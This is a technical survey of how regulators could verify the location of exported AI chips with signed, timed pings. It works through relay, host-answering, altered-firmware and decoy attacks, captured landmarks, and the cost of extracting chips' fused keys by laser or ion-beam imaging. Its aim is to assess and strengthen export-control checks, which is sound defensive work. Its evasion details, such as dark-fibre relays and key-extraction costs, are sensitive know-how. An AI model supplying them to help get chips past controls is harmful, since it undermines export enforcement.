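Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of tying such an attestation to the connection. Some include a random number from the client, some the server's public key, and some a combination. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to prove all seven insecure. An attacker without physical access can make the client accept an attestation from a different machine.

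The published vulnerability in one product, Cocos AI, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and involves an attacker who has obtained the short-lived keys of a TLS connection. The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. By the end of July 2026, a second vendor, Edgeless Systems, had published its own warning, and the proponents of a draft internet standard had withdrawn it.

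A fresh number from the client shows that an attestation is new, but an attacker can pass the number to another machine. Sardar and colleagues therefore want developers to send the attestation after the handshake. They criticise a revised proposal because its attestation still does not include a value derived from a secret shared by the two ends. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to a genuine server, each with a different secret. If the server's attestation included the derived value, it would not match the client's connection.

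*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a different binding, for computers on which one program produces the attestation and another communicates with the client. Protected code on both sides derives a key from the processor. One side encrypts the verifier's fresh number with this key, and the other must decrypt it. If an attacker relays the request to another computer, the keys differ and decryption fails. This works only if nobody can copy the processor-specific key.

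Neither binding shows where the computer is. An attacker can forward the encrypted packets unchanged between a client in Singapore and a server in Shenzhen. The connection still ends at the attested server, and every value matches. Detecting the relay requires either timing the connection or a trustworthy statement of the server's location, such as a cloud provider's certificate.

In all these cases, a verifier has to bind identity, channel and place in one exchange, because an attacker can otherwise combine valid answers from different machines. When an AI chip signs a landmark's fresh number while the clock runs, the exchange binds the chip's key to the measured time, but not automatically to the encrypted connection opened beforehand. If the landmark also uses that connection to check the chip's software or send it a licence, the chip should sign the number together with a value derived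 from the connection's secret. Otherwise one device could answer the timed challenge while another received the licence.

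## Signed pings for AI chips and the attacks a key stops, from 2024

In 2024 Brass and Aarne of IAPS worked out how regulators could use timed, signed replies from AI chips to enforce export controls. They borrowed much of the technique from research on cloud storage, where customers want to know whether a provider has moved their data to a cheaper country. That research mostly assumed a cheat with a small budget, since a provider who moves data saves only a little money and risks a lawsuit, but a company with thousands of smuggled chips can afford to spend much more on cheating.

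### The 2024 proposal

IAPS points out that checking that a chip is not in a restricted country is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, because the check needs only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. It estimates that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only several landmarks. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion, because restricted countries are so close. Covering the whole world might take several dozen landmarks.

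In the Japanese case study, the 933 km circle around Osaka rules out China as the location of the Tokyo chip but reaches North Korea. IAPS considers that location very unlikely because the country has poor internet connections, and a reply from there would have a suspicious network address. These points would not rule out a chip there that used a private line to join the internet in Japan.

Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably hold the key and sign the challenges after a firmware update. IAPS estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a similar figure for the firmware alone, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The difference comes mainly from the number and price of the servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification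 is the new export control battleground* cites a later IAPS estimate of 100–500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

The proposal considers three classes of adversary:

| Class | Behaviour | Examples | Expected effect of an imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks and is very afraid of discovery | US technology companies | Deters them |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but wants to avoid discovery | Shell companies, firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Probably deters them |
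| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and does not mind discovery | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Raises their costs and sometimes catches them |

IAPS compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get past it. It expects the check to deter covert adversaries because they would struggle to keep every reported location plausible. That seems right for someone who manipulates delays by hand, but a relay over a stable private line could pass every day without further effort. The deterrent would then be the relay's cost and the traces it leaves, such as a lease and a building near the landmark. CSET likewise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention.

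### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have since tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a regulator might not have to build its own. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says the software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reports that the software relies on the chips' confidential-computing features. The software is optional, so it will not find chips whose owners want to hide them.

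The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

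The bill is not yet law. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* on 18 November that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The March version lists signed pings as one of about four options, another being periodic inspections, and lets the Commerce Department choose. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original version.

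### Which attacks the key stops

An ordinary ping is unsigned, so any computer can answer it, and because the reply is predictable, an attacker can start sending it early. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker can make a computer appear within a few tens of kilometres of any chosen place by delaying some replies and speeding up others.

Signed replies to fresh challenges prevent much of this, but they do not stop a relay, which can be detected only by the extra travel time it adds. The table covers each attack separately.

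| Attack | Classical name | Does the signing key stop it? | What other defence is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device without the key answers | Impersonation | Yes | None |
| The owner replays an old reply | Replay | Yes, if every challenge is fresh | None |
| The chip replies before the challenge arrives | Distance fraud | Yes, if the chip has to sign an unpredictable number | None |
| The chip passes off a neighbour's reply as its own | Distance hijacking | Yes, if the signature is part of the timed reply | None |
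| An accomplice relays the challenge to the diverted chip | Mafia fraud | No | A strict time limit |
| The host computer answers the timed challenge and the chip signs afterwards | Terrorist fraud | No | A protocol in which the chip itself must answer while the clock runs |
| A captured landmark reports a false time | None, because the definitions assume an honest verifier | No | Protected landmarks, and agreement between several of them |
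| A decoy near the landmark signs with a copy of the key | Impersonation | No | Protection of the key, or another way to identify the chip |

IAPS does not use the classical attack names. The mapping in the table is inferred from the attacks' definitions, and it depends on which equipment counts as the prover.

As long as the key stays secret and the firmware works as designed, the chip is an honest prover, even if its owner is dishonest. A relay attack is then mafia fraud, as in the secure-hardware model of Kılınç and Vaudenay.

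Requesting signatures in advance does not help the owner prepare for a check. If he has the chip sign a billion numbers of his choosing and the landmark then picks a random 128-bit number, the chance that it matches one of them is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹.

Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, which would make a relay unnecessary.

### When the host computer answers the landmark

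An AI accelerator usually has no internet connection of its own, so the host computer handles every message between chip and landmark. Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes this normal arrangement, in which software on the server collects signed evidence from the Nvidia driver and sends it to the verifier.

A later, undated design document based on the IAPS proposal says that the host should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed, and that security measures must stop the host from copying the accelerator's credentials or using them remotely. Protecting the key inside the chip can prevent copying, but no software on the host can prevent remote use, because the owner can replace that software. If a host near the landmark requests signatures from a chip abroad, it is acting as a relay, and only the time limit can expose it.

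The danger is greater if the host answers the timed challenges itself. In the design document, the chip first authenticates itself over an encrypted connection, and the landmark then sends a series of pings, typically twenty, and keeps the shortest RTT. The document does not state whether the chip signs each ping. If it signs only when the connection opens, an owner can cheat as follows:

1. He puts an ordinary server near the landmark and leaves the chip abroad.
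2. The server opens the connection and forwards the landmark's authentication request to the chip, which signs it. The clock is not running yet.
3. The server now holds the temporary key that protects the connection. It uses this key to answer all twenty pings itself, within a millisecond or so.
4. The landmark records a very short RTT and credits it to the chip.

Having the chip sign a record of the pings at the end would not help, because the server could send the chip that record after the timing ended. The Brands–Chaum protocol has the same weakness. The attack is terrorist fraud. Although the chip follows its instructions throughout, the prover is dishonest because in this design it includes the owner's computer.

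No time limit can prevent this fraud, because the chip does nothing during the timed phase. Even a landmark that required a reply within 1 ms would still accept a chip on the other side of the world.

The simplest remedy is for the chip to sign a new number for every ping. Alternatively, a protected processor inside the chip could hold the connection's temporary key and use it to compute the timed replies, which would usually be faster than signing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware, says the company's security processors can already run a complete set of networking software. If such a processor handled the connection, the host would forward encrypted packets but could not answer them.

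The design document also suggests that newer products with a CPU and GPU side by side are safer because the distance between the two is small. That helps only if the landmark can verify that it is talking to that particular CPU. Otherwise the owner can put another computer between the landmark and the CPU.

### How far away a relayed chip can be

Suppose the chip does sign during the timed phase. A relayed challenge travels from the landmark to the accomplice and on to the chip, and the signature returns the same way. The distance formula for a direct reply therefore applies to this path too. The greatest relay distance, measured one way along the path, is

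d = v(T − s)/2

where v is the speed of the signal, T the permitted RTT and s the attacker's fastest signing time. The accomplice's equipment adds some delay as well, but the 79 µs that the relay added in the ProximiTEE experiment would cost the attacker only about 8 km.

Suppose an approved data centre is 50 km from the landmark and a diverted chip is 1,500 km away. Over direct fibre, and ignoring signing time for now, an honest reply from the data centre would take at least 0.5 ms and a relayed reply from the diverted chip at least 15 ms.

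| Permitted RTT | Greatest relay distance in fibre | Greatest relay distance at vacuum speed | Can the diverted chip pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

With a limit of 20 ms, the reply relayed over fibre has 5 ms to spare, so the cable could take a detour of 500 km. The landmark would record a valid signature and an acceptable time.

A limit of 3 ms is stricter than necessary in this case. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal takes at least 10 ms to reach the diverted chip and return, so any limit below 10 ms excludes that chip. A limit of 9 ms would leave the honest data centre 8.5 ms for congestion and indirect routes.

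Signing time makes the calculation less certain. Suppose that a chip normally takes 10 ms to sign, and the landmark permits an RTT of 12 ms. That leaves 2 ms for travel, and the greatest distance in fibre is

200 × (12 − 10)/2 = 200 km

If the owner cuts the signing time to 8 ms, it becomes

200 × (12 − 8)/2 = 400 km

Here, signing 20% faster doubles how far the chip could be from the landmark. Without any assumption about the signing time, the landmark could only place the chip within 1,200 km, which may be too wide a range to exclude a neighbouring country.

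Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a GPU takes to sign a fresh challenge. Neither IAPS nor Intel's description of GPU attestation gives a figure. Other hardware is a poor guide because its response times range from half a second for signatures on early TPMs to microseconds for the much simpler replies that SGX enclaves compute. A regulator needs to know the shortest time an owner could achieve and how much the time varies between honest chips, so an average would not be enough.

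Designers could shorten the signing step in the timed phase by using ECDSA, a common signature method that lets the chip do most of the calculation before it knows the message. Once the challenge arrives, the chip would need only a few quick operations. The prepared values must stay inside the chip, because anyone who has them and a finished signature can work out the signing key.

Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposes a much tighter check. A trusted device inside the data centre, perhaps a locked-down iPhone connected to the internal network, would challenge up to 100,000 GPUs in turn. A GPU that returned its signature within 10 µs could be no more than a mile away. This limit is correct, because light travels 3 km in 10 µs, or 1.5 km each way. But the GPU must also produce the signature within the 10 µs, and Foster gives this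 figure as a target without any measurement.

The trusted device, a phone, would also need to prove its own location, and Foster wants to use satellites for this. He mentions a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but which was empty when the inspectors returned within about two weeks. If the owner moved the phone along with the GPUs, the GPUs would still answer its pings within 10 µs, so the satellite fix would be the only sign of the move.

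### Private fibre and the cost of strict limits

A landmark can base its time limit on physics or on past observations, and the design document that follows the IAPS proposal uses the latter. The landmarks ping each other over known distances and fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay. About 5% of the measured distances between landmarks are still greater than the curve allows.

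An attacker can avoid the queues and detours of ordinary internet traffic by leasing dark fibre (laid but unused cable) between the diverted chip and an accomplice near the landmark. Signals then travel at close to the speed of light in glass.

In the Japanese case, a 20 ms limit could admit a chip in Shanghai, because a direct fibre from there to Osaka would have an RTT of only 13.6 ms. The ping data are misleading because the pings did not take the fastest possible route. They show delays to Osaka of 9.33 ms from Tokyo and 48.48 ms from Shanghai, which makes 20 ms look like a comfortable dividing line.

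Earlier work on geolocation generally assumed, often without saying so, that attackers had no such link. IAPS found no published calculation of how much time an attacker could save with one. The formula for the greatest relay distance gives the farthest away the chip can be, however good the link is, but not the time saved on a particular route.

IAPS estimates that leasing a strand costs $100–1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800–117,000 a month for the route from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. A 1,500 km line would cost about $93,000 to $1.4 million a month at these rates, though the real price would depend on the route and any sea crossing. One strand can serve a whole data centre because challenges and signatures are so small. An IAPS researcher quoted in Transformer says some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. Spread over that many chips, the 1,500 km line would cost $9–140 per chip per month.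 A private link is therefore a serious expense for someone with a handful of smuggled chips, but a minor one for a large operation. Some adversaries already have suitable lines and would pay almost nothing extra.

Radio and satellite lasers could be faster still, but IAPS doubts they would be practical, because converting the signal to and from fibre also takes time. It suggests that regulators could look for unusual routes by running traceroute, which lists the routers on a packet's path, or by consulting internet providers. These methods would reveal the path as far as the accomplice's building. The attacker owns the private line beyond it and can configure his equipment not to appear in traceroute. The provider's records would be more useful as a reason to visit the building and check for AI chips.

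The timing of the checks also affects how long an attacker must keep a relay running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the US export control agency could periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start the pings. If owners can choose when to do so, they need a working relay only then. Unannounced checks would force them to keep it running all the time, and every failure of the line would produce a slow reply.

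A limit based on the vacuum speed of light would remove the advantage of private fibre but would reject many honest chips. To exclude Shanghai at that speed, the Osaka landmark would have to require an RTT below about 9.1 ms, so the honest chip in Tokyo, at 9.33 ms, would narrowly fail. This problem underlies IAPS's estimate of a failure rate above 50%, which is only a rough guide to a network of well-placed landmarks.

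Repeated measurements help with temporary congestion. The landmark can send twenty signed challenges and keep the fastest reply, because a single quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near. The extra attempts do not help a distant attacker if the time limit is based on physics, since all his replies arrive too late, but if it is based on ordinary delays, he gets twenty chances to reply while his network is unusually fast.

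Repeating a ping cannot remove the delay from a permanently indirect route, but using a closer landmark often avoids it. Shanghai is about 1,760 km from Tokyo, so a landmark in Tokyo could allow a round trip of 11.7 ms and still rule out a chip in Shanghai, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Tokyo should easily meet that limit if it signs quickly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located one rented GPU to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, but another only to within 298 km because the nearest honest landmark was farther away.

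Closer landmarks may not be enough near a border. The estimated price for the link between Kaliningrad and Gdansk implies a cable about 125 km long, with a round-trip time of 1.25 ms. If signing times varied by 1 ms between honest chips, this variation could mask most of the round-trip time. The design document suggests supplementing the timing with authenticated satellite signals in such places, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

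### False and captured landmarks

All these calculations depend on the landmark being genuine and reporting the times correctly. An attacker can try to imitate a landmark or take control of a real one.

Imitation matters mainly when the chip does the timing. IAPS mentions region locking, in which a chip stops working if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted place. Such a chip might work out its position by pinging several well-known servers. In Semiconductor Engineering, Scott Best says an owner could defeat this by putting the chip in a private data centre and setting up false versions of Google's servers. The chip would register a Google server as 5 ms away when the reply had come from a machine in the same building. Best proposes making the servers authenticate themselves, which a false server cannot do without the real servers' keys.

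The owner could still relay messages from the genuine servers, and the chip would have to detect the delay with its own clock. If the owner could make that clock run at half speed, the chip would measure a 30 ms wait as 15 ms. When the landmark does the timing, the owner cannot slow the clock. A false landmark would not help the owner either, because regulators read the results from their own servers.

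A captured landmark is much more dangerous. It can send a genuine challenge to a diverted chip, receive a genuine signature after 48 ms, and report that the reply took 1 ms. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could move a device's apparent position by about 700 km. That study estimated positions from many measurements. If a check relies on the nearest landmark alone, an attacker who captures that landmark can make a chip anywhere in the world pass.

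Honest landmarks may not reveal that a captured landmark's result is false. Suppose a captured landmark in Tokyo reports an RTT of 1 ms for a chip in Shanghai, while an honest one in Osaka measures 48.48 ms. The first result places the chip within 100 km of Tokyo and the second within 4,848 km of Osaka. The smaller circle lies inside the larger one, so the two results are consistent. An honest landmark close to the diverted chip might measure a time short enough to contradict the false result, but the owner can prevent this by delaying the chip's replies to that landmark.

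The regulator can instead require short ping times from several landmarks near the approved site. This makes a false pass harder but also makes an honest chip more likely to fail. The table assumes three nearby landmarks and an honest chip that meets each landmark's time limit 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Honest chip passes | Captured landmarks needed to clear a distant chip | Captured landmarks needed to make an honest chip fail |
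|---|---|---|---|
| At least one short time | 99.9% | 1 | 3 |
| At least two short times | 97.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Three short times | 72.9% | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two out of three landmarks seems a sensible compromise. But a single bad connection at the data centre would slow the replies to all three, so the honest chip's results would not be independent. An attacker might also capture all three at once if the landmarks ran the same faulty software.

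The design document based on the IAPS proposal recommends a method that still works when a certain fraction of landmarks have been captured. It also suggests running the landmarks' software in secure enclaves that can attest to it. But somebody with access to the building could still move or tamper with the machine. IAPS is especially concerned about landmarks in China, where the army could physically reach them. A check that only has to confirm that chips are in permitted countries can avoid this risk by keeping its landmarks out of restricted countries.

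The operator of the landmarks could also falsify the results without attacking anything. Nvidia's software uses Nvidia's own servers, and the company earns money from the sales that the checks are supposed to police. CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified organisation run both the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports.

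## Extracted keys and decoys near the landmark, 2025–2026

If a chip's owner has copied its signing key, an honest landmark a few kilometres from an approved data centre can clear the chip even when it is on another continent. The owner loads the key onto a small server, the decoy, at the approved address. When the landmark sends its random number, the decoy signs it at once. The signature is valid and the measured time is accurate, but that time gives the distance to the decoy rather than to the chip. Tee and Happel cite this attack as their reason for wanting to identify chips by something other than a key.

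With a decoy, the diverted chip takes no part in the check, so it can run in a data centre that has no internet connection. For a relay, the chip would have to be switched on, connected and ready to sign whenever a landmark sent a challenge, over a line that somebody has to lease and maintain.

### Why better timing does not help

Suppose again that the approved data centre is 50 km from the landmark and the diverted chip is 1,500 km away. Assume the chip takes 1 ms to sign and the decoy, an ordinary server 10 km from the landmark, takes 0.2 ms. Over direct fibre, the landmark would measure 1.5 ms for an honest chip, 16 ms for a relay and 0.3 ms for the decoy.

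| Permitted RTT | Honest chip (1.5 ms) | Relay to the diverted chip (16 ms) | Decoy (0.3 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3 ms | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1 ms | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A limit of 3 ms stops the relay, but a much stricter limit would reject the honest chip and still accept the decoy. In general, an honest chip at distance d needs at least 2d/v + s to respond, where v is the signal speed and s is the signing time. A decoy that is no farther away and signs at least as fast can therefore meet any limit that the honest chip can meet.

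Reducing jitter, the variation in signing time, removes spare time that a relay could use, but a decoy doesn't need it. If the landmark rejected replies that came faster than a real GPU could sign, the decoy could wait 1.2 ms before answering and vary the wait to match a real GPU's jitter.

Adding landmarks does not expose a decoy at the approved address, because the decoy is as far from each landmark as the chip should be. An owner who has lost access to the building would need several decoys, and a theorem by Chandran and colleagues shows that several are enough.

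One server can also stand in for many chips, since 10,000 keys take up less than a megabyte. The landmark could challenge all 10,000 chips at once and require every answer within 3 ms. At 0.2 ms per signature, one processor core could produce 14 signatures in the time left after the signal's travel time. The owner would then need about 700 cores, or roughly a dozen large servers, which cost little compared with 10,000 AI accelerators.

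*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes timed checks as harder to fool than GPS because an adversary would need to relay signals at the speed of light, but that reason holds only while the key stays in the chip.

### Relays, altered firmware and decoys compared

Every formal definition of terrorist fraud excludes a prover that gives away its long-term key, so a decoy does not count as terrorist fraud. A protocol can therefore satisfy the strictest definition and still accept a decoy. The secure-hardware model of Kılınç and Vaudenay does not cover decoys either, because it assumes that the key never leaves the hardware.

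In an attack that falls between the relay and the decoy, the attacker alters the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The altered firmware gives a server near the landmark the temporary key for the chip's connection, so the server can answer the timed pings. This is terrorist fraud, like the version in which the host computer answers, and it fails if the long-term key has to sign every number.

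| | Accomplice without the key | Server with a shared session secret | Decoy with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner needs | A fast link to the diverted chip | Altered firmware that the chip will run | A copy of the signing key |
| The diverted chip's part | Signs during the timed phase | Opens the connection | None |
| What the owner can fake | A nearby chip, within the slack | A nearby chip, for one connection | A nearby chip, until somebody revokes the key |
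| What exposes it | A strict time limit, or traces of the link | A check of the firmware | Nothing in the exchange itself |

Nvidia's design makes altered firmware difficult to hide. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) uses patents, driver code and original measurements to reconstruct how an H100 proves its identity. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It combines a secret stored in its fuses with hashes of the firmware to derive an attestation key, and uses that key to sign its reports. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key, and the hashes in the report would not match Nvidia's reference values. To get around this, an owner would need a flaw that let him take control after the GPU had measured its firmware. If the flaw also let him read the attestation key, he could make a decoy without opening the chip.

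The derivation also affects how long a stolen key remains useful. After an update to the measured firmware, the chip would derive a new attestation key, so a thief who had copied only the old one would probably have to steal the new one too. A thief who had the fused secret could derive the new key.

### What Nvidia promises about the fused key

According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* likewise says the GPU never exposes its private signing key to software, firmware or the host.

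These descriptions concern access through the chip's own circuits. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say the design should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to eavesdrop on the connection between GPU and CPU, but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe the wiring inside, which they consider difficult and very likely to damage the chip permanently.

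A RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Their designers assumed shared cloud servers, where the attacker is usually another customer rather than the person holding the chip.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute is more optimistic. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), he points out that the key is on the die, the piece of silicon, and is "very small and difficult to remove". The article says removing it would take highly specialised tools, though this might not stop a motivated actor. Such tools are expensive, but laboratories rent them out by the hour.

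No one seems to have published an extraction of the fused key from a leading Nvidia accelerator. TEE.fail forged the CPU's attestation but borrowed a genuine one for the GPU. The evidence that extraction might be possible comes from other chips.

### Reading memory with a laser

In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) used a microscope that chip companies normally use to find faults. Infrared light passes through silicon, so the microscope can examine the transistors from the back of the chip. The response it measures from a memory cell depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. The team recorded images of chips containing known keys and trained neural networks to read the bits, without needing to know how the chips were laid out.

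| Chip | Manufacturing process | Target | Cost of training images at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx Kintex UltraScale, a reprogrammable chip | 20 nm | A 256-bit key in battery-backed memory | $509 |
| Intel Cyclone IV, a reprogrammable chip | 60 nm | 16 bits in registers | $667 |
| Texas Instruments MSP430, a microcontroller | 180 nm | 512 bits in working memory | $6,500–52,000 |

The higher figure for the MSP430 applies when the rest of its memory holds random data. Buying the equipment would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, depending on the technique.

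Most of this is a one-off expense. Once the networks can read one chip, a single image may be enough to read another of the same model. An image took 2 to 13 minutes, or about $10–65 of microscope time. The team expected the method to transfer between chips, but tested the networks only on new images of the same chip.

The attacker also needs a training chip that accepts keys of his choice, so the method cannot extract keys fused at the factory, as Krachenfels and colleagues concede. It can target other keys that a chip unlocks with its fused key and then holds in ordinary memory. An AI chip's attestation key, if derived from a fused secret, might be exposed in a similar way, but the experiments did not test this. Tee and Happel cite the work as evidence that an adversary could extract a GPU's key, but it supports that claim only indirectly.

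### Reading the fuses of a microcontroller

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, extracted data from the one-time-programmed memory of the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize for extracting the chip's secrets. The chip stores keys in antifuses, thin insulating layers that a high voltage permanently breaks down to record a 1.

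Suppliers had described the state of such memory as "virtually impossible to detect". The known method of cutting out and imaging individual bits would have cost more than $500,000 for a 256-bit key. Zonenberg and colleagues instead scanned the memory with a focused ion beam, a beam of charged atoms that made programmed and blank bits look different. They imaged a block of 4,096 bits in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation.

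Finding where each bit was stored took two test chips and about three days. After that, reading a key takes roughly a day of preparation and a few hours on the machine, and needs only one target chip. The team quotes a university price of $200 an hour for the machine and $165 an hour for staff, so twelve hours on the machine with staff costs $4,380.

The result is limited because the bits are stored in pairs that share a contact, and the image shows only whether at least one bit in each pair is a 1. If the neighbouring bits are blank, the attacker gets the whole key. If they hold unrelated random data, a 256-bit key keeps about 176 bits of uncertainty, far too much to guess. A designer can also store the opposite value beside each bit, so that every pair looks the same. Zonenberg and colleagues think attackers may eventually be able to read the two bits separately, and advise against assuming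 that any semiconductor memory is unreadable.

The method destroys the chip because it removes the wiring above the memory. If every chip has its own key, the method is almost useless for making a decoy, since the owner needs the accelerator to keep working after its key is extracted. Another entrant in the same competition extracted the RP2350's fuse contents by fault injection, which disturbs a chip's operation to make it misbehave. Such attacks are a greater concern here because they don't require taking the chip apart.

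### From a microcontroller to an AI accelerator

The RP2350 uses a 40 nm process, while the H100 uses one from TSMC's 5 nm family. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that neon beams have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nm, so focused ion beam tools have improved too, but newer chips still leave much less room for error.

The manufacturing process alone does not show how large the key memory cells are. The cells in the 20 nm Xilinx chip were about 3 µm across, larger than those in the 180 nm microcontroller, because designers often enlarge cells to reduce electrical leakage. The laser spot was about 1 µm wide, and better lenses can resolve about 0.2 µm. Nvidia does not seem to have published its fuse type or cell size.

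Practicing the extraction also costs much more on an accelerator. Zonenberg and colleagues could program blank microcontrollers with test patterns and discard them. An attacker cannot write new keys into a GPU's factory fuses, and every mistake may ruin a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. If the GPU stores its secret in encrypted form, the attacker must also find the decryption circuit among billions of transistors.

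Packaging makes some attacks harder and others easier. Gu and colleagues stress the dense connections and protective layers of modern GPUs. Krachenfels and colleagues note that advanced chips increasingly come in flip-chip packages, which mount the silicon face down and can leave its back accessible to a laser. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) says that published physical attacks on systems running language models mostly target conventional single-chip designs, but it calls attacks equally realistic on chiplet designs, which combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

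An attacker may not need to see the fuses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that well-resourced criminal groups could use commercially available tools to attack compact signature circuits by measuring their power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. This judgment concerns small security blocks proposed for future chips, so it does not show that Nvidia's current security processor is vulnerable.

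The microcontroller study therefore shows that fuses can in principle be read, but its price and success rate may not apply to an H100. A state laboratory could plausibly extract an accelerator's key while keeping the chip intact, but nobody has yet demonstrated this publicly.

### What a key might cost

There appears to be no published 2026 estimate of the cost per key for a leading AI chip, and Tee and Happel give none. Happel has a commercial interest in the question because he works for TamperSec, which develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement posted by Jonathan H on the forum LessWrong.

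A rough calculation can still show what matters most. AI Frontiers mentions a case in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or at most about $37,500 per chip. Suppose that developing a working, non-destructive method for one model of accelerator costs $5 million, which is purely an assumption. Each further chip then costs something for laboratory time and staff:

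- $2,400 would pay for eight hours on a laser microscope at $300 an hour.
- $10,000 is the upper end of the daily rental for a reverse-engineering laboratory in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a design for chips with AI models built into their circuits.
- $50,000 is that work's minimum for physically reverse-engineering such a chip.

The table adds each chip's share of the development cost.

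| Number of keys extracted | At $2,400 per chip | At $10,000 per chip | At $50,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $52,400 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $7,400 | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,900 | $10,500 | $50,500 |

For 10,000 chips, the cost per key ranges from 8% to 135% of the chip's price, and for 100 chips it exceeds the price in every case. Breakage adds about $4,200 per surviving chip if the work ruins one chip in ten. Smugglers have to cover these costs from their markup, so extraction can become unprofitable well before its cost reaches the chip's $37,500 price.

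*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it economically implausible to probe or edit thousands of chips individually, even for a highly capable state, but gives no calculation. If each chip occupies a machine for a full working day, 40 machines would take a year to process 10,000 chips, which supports that view. If handling took almost no time and each chip needed only a 13-minute scan, one machine running day and night could finish in about three months. Whether the claim holds depends on how long it takes to remove, prepare and refit each GPU, and on how many survive.

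A relay is often cheaper than extracting keys. At IAPS's rates for leased fibre, a 1,500 km line shared by 10,000 chips would cost about $335–5,040 per chip over three years. The owner of that many chips would have little reason to extract keys if the landmark's time limit let the relay pass. With only 100 chips, the line would cost $33,500–504,000 per chip, and extraction might be cheaper. A strict time limit cannot detect a decoy, but it can force someone smuggling many chips to use a more difficult and probably more expensive attack than a relay.

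### One key for many chips

These costs are for chips that each have their own key, as Nvidia's GPUs do. If all chips of one model shared a signing key, extracting it once would be enough for all of them. The owner could then use a method that destroys the chip. Even with $5 million for development, $50,000 for the extraction and $37,500 for the destroyed chip, the cost would be about $509 per chip for 10,000 chips. Spread over the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, it would be about $11 per chip.

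The manufacturer's secrets pose a similar risk. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of certificates in which an Nvidia authority certifies each GPU's identity key. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could create a new key on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a GPU. Landmarks could prevent this by recording every chip's public key before export and accepting only those keys. That would not help if someone stole copies of the private keys that the factory had kept. The 1991 proposal for tamper-proof identity cards avoided this danger by having the authority erase its copy.

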